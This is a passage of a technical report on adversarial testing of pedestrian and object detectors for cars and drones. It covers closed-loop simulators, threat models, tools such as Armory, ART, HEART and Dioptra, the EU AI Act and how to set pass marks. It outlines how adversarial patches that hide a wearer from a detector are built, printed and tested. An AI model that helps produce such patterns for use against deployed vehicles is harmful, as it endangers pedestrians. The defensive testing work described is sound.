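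### Testing in a closed loop

A test on recorded images uses the same frames whatever the model does. On the road, each decision affects the next frame. For example, a car that brakes late gets closer to a sign. To include this effect, the framework needs closed-loop testing, which connects the model to a simulator that responds to the driving commands.

PASS has separate modules for the driving system, the simulated vehicle and road, the attacks, the defences and the scoring, plus a bridge that carries sensor data and commands. An attack can place an object in the scene, alter sensor data as it crosses the bridge, or replace a component of the driving system. The tester describes the scenario and selects the components in text files, so they can change the detector without rewriting the rest.

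A newer tool, *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), combines offline and closed-loop testing. Offline, it alters the images in a dataset and compares the model's outputs with the correct answers. In a closed loop, an adapter intercepts each camera frame from the simulator, alters it and passes it to the model, while a controller checks for collisions and lane departures. PerturbationDrive applies natural disturbances such as fog, blur and raindrops, along with some artificial patterns, but not optimised attacks. It can concentrate a disturbance on the parts of the image that most influence the model's output, but this is much weaker than searching for the most damaging pixel changes. A tester could use the same simulator connections for an adversarial patch.

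Results from an earlier version show why a segmentation score can't replace a driving score. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found that simulated snow hardly affected a segmentation network, whose mean IoU fell from 0.66 to 0.64. But a lane-keeping network completed only 30% of its drives in snow in one simulator, and 96% in another. Random bright and dark pixels reduced the segmentation score to 0.41, yet the lane-keeping network completed at least 96% of its drives in both simulators. The two tasks used different networks, so the comparison between them isn't exact, but the gap between simulators shows how much the choice of scenario can matter.

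#### What the framework has to fix in advance

To compare two detectors fairly, the framework must test them on the same road, with the same starting distance, speed, weather and traffic. The rest of the driving system should also be the same, including the tracker's thresholds and the strength of the brakes. If the tester wants to know how safe a particular vehicle is, these settings should come from that vehicle.

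Tests that alter images during a drive must account for the time this takes. At 30 frames per second, all the processing for each frame must fit within 33.3 milliseconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded one kind of blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds, and the delay itself could have caused failures. A gradient attack with 40 steps per frame would often take too long too. The tester can pause the simulator while the attack runs, but this assumes an attacker who can compute instantly. A patch avoids the problem because the tester optimises it before the drive and the simulator only has to draw it.

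The safety measure should reflect how bad the outcome is. PASS records whether the car stops, whether it crosses the stop line, and by how far, so it distinguishes a car that stops half a metre late from one that never brakes. In pedestrian tests, impact speed would be useful as well as the collision rate. Each scenario also needs a run with an ordinary sign, shirt or cone for comparison.

Some systems don't produce bounding boxes to score. The lane-keeping network turns each image directly into steering and throttle commands, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. For such a robot, the natural measure is how often an attack makes it fail a task it otherwise completes, such as putting a cup on a shelf. Errors in single movements are a poor measure because the robot may detect that it has missed the cup and try again.

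#### Realism and cost

The simulator also has to resemble the road closely enough. Shen and colleagues compared a detector's confidence in an attacked stop sign during 20 real drives and one simulated drive, and found an average correlation of 0.75. They consider this sufficient for testing such attacks. But confidence usually rises as a car approaches a sign, so two drives could correlate well even if the attack were much stronger in one of them. Comparing the longest run of misses in each drive would be more relevant to the tracker.

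Closed-loop tests take much longer than tests on recorded images. By default, PerturbationDrive's search for failures can run up to 7,500 simulations of 30 seconds each, or 62.5 hours of driving. Testing five attacks and an ordinary sign in the 45 PASS scenarios, with ten runs of each, would take 2,700 simulations, or 22.5 hours if each also lasted 30 seconds. Several computers can share the work, but the hardware is a burden for small teams, which is why two of the five winning teams in a hacking competition that used an early version of PASS asked for an online service. Real vehicles cost far more, about $250,000 each according to an estimate cited by Shen and colleagues, and testing them also requires a site where they can crash safely.

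## How is such a framework used before a system is deployed?

Suppose a carmaker has to decide whether to install a supplier's finished pedestrian detector. Finding a weakness on a real vehicle is expensive, so testers first attack the detector alone, then try only the most damaging attacks with printed patches, in simulators and on cars. The first test campaign might take several weeks, and testers have to repeat much of it whenever the supplier retrains the detector.

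### A campaign for the pedestrian detector

#### Agreeing on the threat model

The carmaker, the supplier and the tester first write down who the attacker is and what they can do. In this example, the attacker sells rucksacks with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from the car and covers at most 10% of the wearer's bounding box. The attacker has bought one of the cars and extracted the detector from it, so the test is white-box. The car approaches at up to 30 mph, by day and by night, and the attacker can't change data inside the car's computer.

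The supplier and the tester need to agree on the threat model before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the supplier can call every successful attack unrealistic, or the tester can keep widening the threat model until an attack succeeds. The document that records the threat model should also state the pass mark.

#### Connecting the model and checking the test

The tester writes the adapters and freezes everything that affects the output, including the weights, the image preparation and the confidence threshold. The supplier's model file could contain hidden code, so the tester should open it in a container with no network access. A flaw in the attack library ART lets a model file run code, and its severity is 9.8 out of 10, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

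Testers next run sanity checks to confirm that the detector reaches its published accuracy on clean images, that its gradient matches small measured changes in the loss, and that the attacks break an undefended detector.

The test images must also be new to the detector. In its slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) warns that testers "will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when they divide data between training and testing, and advises them to save some data for later.

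#### Running the cheap attacks first

The table estimates the computing time on one graphics card for 5,000 test images. The first two rows assume that each model run or gradient computation takes a tenth of a second. The other rows use the time that Winter and colleagues measured for OSFD, 44 seconds per image on an NVIDIA TITAN RTX.

| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try 20 patches saved from earlier tests | 100,000 model runs | 2.8 hours |
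| Make 10 new patches and try them | 200,000 gradients, 50,000 model runs | 6.9 hours |
| OSFD, one setting | 5,000 images at 44 seconds | 61 hours |
| OSFD, four budgets with three random seeds each | 12 settings | 733 hours |

Testing a patch takes much less computation than testing a change to the whole image, because the tester optimises the patch once and pastes it into every picture, whereas OSFD has to start again for each image. OSFD also falls outside the agreed threat model, since a rucksack can't change the whole camera frame. The tester might still run OSFD to compare the detector with others, but the result shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

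Testing 12 settings on all 5,000 images would take a month on one card. The tester can instead run all 12 on 500 images, which takes 73 hours, and then run only the strongest on the full set, for a total of 134 hours on one card or about a day and a half on four. The smaller sample is good enough for choosing between settings. If the detector fails on about half the images, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points with 500 images and 1.4 with 5,000.

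If one of the saved patches already pushes the model's failure rate above the permitted level, the supplier can start on a fix the same day without waiting for the slower attacks. If all the automatic attacks fail, a specialist or an AI agent tries to build an adaptive attack. This step usually takes the most human time, and the threat model should include a time limit for it.

The tester can't rely only on the attacks in a published benchmark. Winter and colleagues left out patches, and their benchmark has no attack designed to make objects vanish because no recent attack of the kind they wanted had public code. Making objects vanish is the most important attack goal for a pedestrian detector, so the tester would have to build such an attack by combining an existing search method with a loss that lowers the evidence for a person.

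#### Confirming the worst cases

The tester next prints the most damaging patches, along with an ordinary rucksack design as a control. They should also print one or two patches that did less damage in digital tests, because roof patches and ground strips swapped ranks once printed in Woo and Lee's tests.

Testers can reduce the number of prints by first inserting patches digitally into photographs of real scenes. DARPA's testbed Armory includes the DAPRICOT dataset, which contains over 1,000 photographs of green boards in 15 scenes. Each scene has three board shapes at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Software replaces the green area with any patch the tester chooses and adjusts the patch to the recorded lighting. The tester can therefore design patches for a new detector, which isn't possible with the patches already photographed for APRICOT. DAPRICOT doesn't test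 the effects of printing, so it can't replace the final photographs of printed patches.

The patches that survive printing go into the closed-loop simulator, and the worst of them go to a test track.

#### Fixing, retesting and retraining

If one pattern hides the wearer too often, the supplier will probably try adversarial training. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different goals, such as disturbing predicted positions and changing predicted labels, made a detector more robust than training on any single attack.

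The tester should withhold some attacks, as well as some images, from the supplier for the retest. They should also compare the repaired detector with one trained for equally long on ordinary images. In the same benchmark, extra training on ordinary images alone more than doubled YOLOv3's score under one attack, so a better score after a fix doesn't show that the fix caused the improvement.

The same problem affects every later retraining. The saved patches were fitted to the old weights and may fail on the new ones just because the weights have changed. They make a good quick check, but the tester also has to optimise new patches. The two steps together take under ten hours by the estimate above, so they can run overnight after each retraining. CDAO recommends linking tests to the software that trains and stores models, so that the tests run automatically. The tester can leave the adaptive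 attack and the printed tests until the supplier changes the architecture, the camera or a defence, or until the overnight scores get clearly worse.

### Making a run repeatable with Armory

Somebody who doubts a test result must be able to run the test again months later. Armory puts the settings for an evaluation in a configuration file. The command `armory run`, followed by the file's name, starts a Docker container, runs the whole evaluation, saves the results and removes the container. The next run then starts with the same installed software, even if the last tester changed something.

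The model, data and evaluation script can come from outside repositories, so the file should name an exact version of each. Otherwise, a later run may download a different model. Even with fixed versions, results can differ between runs because graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order. Running the same file twice shows how large these differences are.

Armory implements each attack and defence as a subclass of the corresponding ART class, which makes them interchangeable. A tester can try a second attack by changing only the configuration. Each evaluation belongs to a scenario, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, as well as the data and metrics. Armory's *Scenarios* describes one for satellite images in which the attacker tries to disable a Faster R-CNN detector with a patch smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. The results below show the mAP on 100 images,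 with and without JPEG compression as a defence.

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | No defence | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

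Compression helped a little against the two larger Masked PGD patches, but it made results slightly worse in the other four tests and lowered clean mAP by 18%. A team that tested only the two larger patches would conclude that compression helps. It only has to change the attack in a configuration file to find out otherwise.

Because a defence is so easy to swap in, it may also be tested only against attacks that don't account for it. In another Armory scenario, JPEG compression raised a satellite-image classifier's accuracy under attack from 6% to 40%, but the attack was generated using the undefended model. Armory labels this result grey-box, and the scenario also calls for adaptive attacks.

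### From GARD to armory-library

Armory came out of a DARPA research programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* explains that most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and that the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security. DARPA wanted defences against broad categories of attack and a testbed that would measure them in realistic scenarios.

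In December 2021, DARPA publicly released the results of its GARD programme, including Armory, ART and the APRICOT photographs. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had worked on the collection. Google Research also contributed deliberately weak defences, called "test dummies", so that people could practise finding faults. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the release with cryptography, where inviting outsiders to attack systems has helped to improve them.

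GARD has since ended. The *armory-testbed* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a notice that the original testbed is only for GARD participants and that others should use its successor, armory-library. The original code was last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

The successor is a Python library that testers call from their own programs. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, it evaluates a model first on normal data, then under attack, and finally under attack with a defence, computing the same scores each time. It records the settings and results in MLflow, a common tool for tracking experiments. The library is easier to fit into a company's existing software than the old testbed, but a company that wants a container now has to provide its own.

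Fixing software versions can also keep the team from using newer features. A dependency list in the same entry ties armory-library to ART 1.15.1, but ART added support for version 8 and later of the YOLO detector in 1.20.0. The team may need two environments to both repeat its old results exactly and use the new wrapper.

### JATIC and HEART

The US military's main effort to make such tools usable is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme. CDAO divides testing into four levels: the model alone, the model within a system, the people who work with it, and realistic missions. JATIC covers only the first level and started with image classification and object detection. CDAO chose to focus on the model alone because the same tools can serve many missions, while later tests require knowledge of each system.

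In its slides, CDAO lists the lack of experienced AI testers as one of the main problems. The office wants to bring testers without machine-learning expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". That seems a reasonable aim for running known attacks correctly, but an adaptive attack on an unusual defence probably falls in the remaining 10% or 20%.

JATIC's adversarial tool is the HEART library, which includes an application for people who write little code. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* introduces the library through Amelia, a fictional test engineer who has to check a drone's object detector. She worries that a nearly invisible sticker could make the detector mistake a tank for a civilian car.

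In the first part, Amelia loads five overhead street images and a DETR detector. She measures the detector's mAP before attacking it and gets a perfect 1. The code discards the dataset's labels and uses the detector's own confident boxes as the correct answers, so any detector would do well on this test, but the tutorial presents the score as confirmation that the detector works. The output also lists skis, a snowboard and a mobile phone, which are unlikely to be visible in these pictures, and the score doesn't measure such mistakes.

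The clean score is always 1 under this method, so a later drop shows how much an attack changed the output. But Amelia can't use it to judge whether the detector was good enough to deploy in the first place, and a real tester who copied the code would skip this most basic check. Five images are also far too few for a release decision, though the tutorial uses so few only to save computing time.

### What is still maintained in 2026

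JATIC appears to be running. CDAO's *Analytic Tools*, which is recent enough to use the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, describes JATIC as a current programme but gives no budget. CDAO now reports to the department's chief technology officer instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this could sideline CDAO's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the office could now move faster.

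There is less evidence of continuing work on the adversarial tools:

| Tool | Latest release | Later signs of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Armory | Retired | Last code change in January 2024 |
| armory-library | June 2024 | Code changes until at least July 2025 |
| HEART | July 2025 | Package listing updated in October 2025 |

The dates come from Ecosyste.ms for armory-library and the package index piwheels for HEART. In spring 2026, depscope's *armory-library* page and its HEART listing still showed the same versions. Software can remain useful without new releases, but someone has to add attacks on recent detectors.

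Some of JATIC's other tools have had clearer support. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) announced a one-year, $2.2 million award to develop its tools for natural disturbances and for showing which parts of an image influenced a model. A newer project, Checkmaite, combines JATIC tools in one application. The company OpenTeams now maintains it (OpenTeams, *Checkmaite*). Its guide, OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, covers data quality, natural disturbances and explanations, but neither HEART nor Armory, so a tester who followed only that guide could finish without running an adversarial attack.

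JATIC tests only the model, so later tests have to catch failures in the complete system. The Pentagon office that oversees operational testing lost many staff in 2025, when it had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list. Remaining staff told the US Government Accountability Office that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The finding covers all weapons, not just those with AI, but it is a reason not to rely on later tests to find what a model test missed.

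### Dioptra and FaRADAI

Teams outside defence can also use Dioptra, an open-source testbed from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released version 1.0 in 2024. A tester builds an experiment from small Python tasks, such as loading data, running an attack and computing scores. Dioptra queues the jobs and records the inputs, the versions of the parts and the results. Several people can share one installation through a web page. Dioptra automates more of the record-keeping than armory-library, but somebody has to run the server, and the tester still has to choose or write suitable attacks.

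The benchmark by Winter and colleagues received money from FaRADAI, a European Defence Fund project. It gives military developers a common way to compare detectors and training methods. But it leaves out both physical attacks and patches, so it would not cover Amelia's tank. A defence ministry would need separate tests for camouflage and stickers.

### What rules and standards require

The most direct legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against adversarial examples, which the article explicitly covers. It doesn't prescribe an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.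 Together, the two articles make a good case for adversarial testing of a system that someone might attack, but the developer must choose and justify the method.

Whether Article 15 applies depends on where the detector is. If it is a safety component in a city's traffic-control system, it can count as high-risk under the Act, and the article then applies directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to a detector in an ordinary car, because cars already need approval under separate EU laws. However, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act would not cover the drone, because systems used only for military or defence purposes are exempt.

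Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply to uses such as traffic control from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Developers should take the date from the consolidated law, because older guides give the original timetable.

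The other documents leave even more open:

| Document | What it provides | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Voluntary terms and categories for attacks and defences | Whether to test, which attacks to run and what counts as a pass |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A process for arguing that AI in road vehicles is safe, with supporting evidence | The choice of attacks and any numerical pass mark |
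| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | An overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Which way to use |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | A method for using formal proofs of robustness | The property to prove and the range of inputs |

ISO/PAS 8800 deals mainly with safety, and carmakers handle deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Neither clearly covers a rucksack printed with an adversarial pattern, which is a deliberate attack but enters through the camera, as an unusual shirt would, without breaking into any computer. The carmaker should make one team responsible for testing it, or the safety and cybersecurity teams may each assume that the other has done so.

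### Choosing a pass mark

There is no official number, so the carmaker has to derive one from what the car needs to do. At 30 mph, the car in the earlier examples needs 26.4 metres to brake, and it has to detect the person for several frames before it starts braking. The requirement might be that the car detects the wearer in time to stop on at least 99% of approaches. This is more useful than a minimum mAP because each failure could injure someone.

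The number of trials follows from the requirement. If the car passes n independent approaches in a row, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% once

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which takes 299 approaches. With a single failure, the number rises to 473. At five minutes per approach, 299 take about 25 hours on a test track, so a carmaker might do most of them in a simulator and use the track to check that the simulator is realistic.

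The calculation covers only the pattern tested. The tester can sample approaches at random, but an attacker doesn't choose patterns that way, so the trials need to use the worst pattern found in the earlier stages. Even then, 299 successes don't rule out a worse pattern.

The 99% also needs a justification. For ordinary failures, engineers can multiply the chance of a failure by how often the situation occurs, but nobody knows how often someone will sell adversarial rucksacks, and a successful attack may encourage others. Engineers could instead compare the pattern with the ordinary rucksack and allow only a small increase in the failure rate, such as two percentage points. This comparison shows whether the attack adds much to a risk the carmaker has already accepted, but it is a poor test if the detector often misses ordinary rucksacks too.

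The carmaker could release the system with restrictions instead of simply approving or rejecting it. If the car reliably detects the wearer only within 20 metres, it can't stop in time at 30 mph, but at 15 mph it needs only 6.6 metres. The carmaker could therefore lower the system's speed limit while the supplier works on a fix. A second sensor might also justify release, provided that the tester has attacked both sensors together.

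The fixed set of attacks is best used to block releases. If a valid attack makes a new version miss the pass mark, that version should not be released, and a computer can enforce this rule after every retraining. A person should decide whether to release a version that passes, because a low attack success rate can also mean that the attacks were weak.

### What the report should state

A reader who wasn't involved should be able to tell what the tester tried and how far the result applies. For the pedestrian detector, the report might contain the following:

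| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Identifier of the exact weights, image preparation, confidence threshold |
| Threat model | Pattern on a rucksack, up to 10% of the person's box, attacker knows the weights |
| Attacks | Settings and measured patch sizes, including attacks that failed or didn't apply |
| Effort | 134 hours of computing and two weeks of work by one specialist |
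| Scores | Clean images, ordinary rucksack and worst pattern, by distance and light, with confidence intervals |
| Physical tests | Printer, fabric, camera, number of approaches |
| Unresolved warnings | A black-box attack did better than a white-box one |
| Limits | Not tested in snow; valid until the next retraining |

The conclusion should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "the worst of 30 patterns hid the wearer on 0.4% of approaches" rather than "the detector is robust."

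### Handling the attack files

A successful test campaign produces a file containing a pattern that anyone with a printer could use to hide from the car. Publishing the exact settings, random seed and model weights would be almost as risky as publishing the file, because someone could use them to recreate the pattern.

There are good reasons to share some of this. The supplier needs the pattern to repair the detector, other researchers need enough detail to check the result, and Draper's argument for openness applies to test methods in general. But a published pattern could still work on some cars years later, because cars can stay on the road for a long time and some owners may not install an update promptly. It might also work on other manufacturers' detectors, particularly those with the same backbone.

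A sensible compromise is to publish the attack code, the threat model and the scores, but restrict access to patterns fitted to a detector in use. The tester can include a cryptographic hash of each pattern file in the report, so that an auditor can later confirm it is the same file without the hash revealing the pattern. Before publishing a pattern, the tester should try it on other connected detectors and warn any manufacturer whose model it fools. The tester should also count the printed copies after each session and destroy them when the campaign is over.
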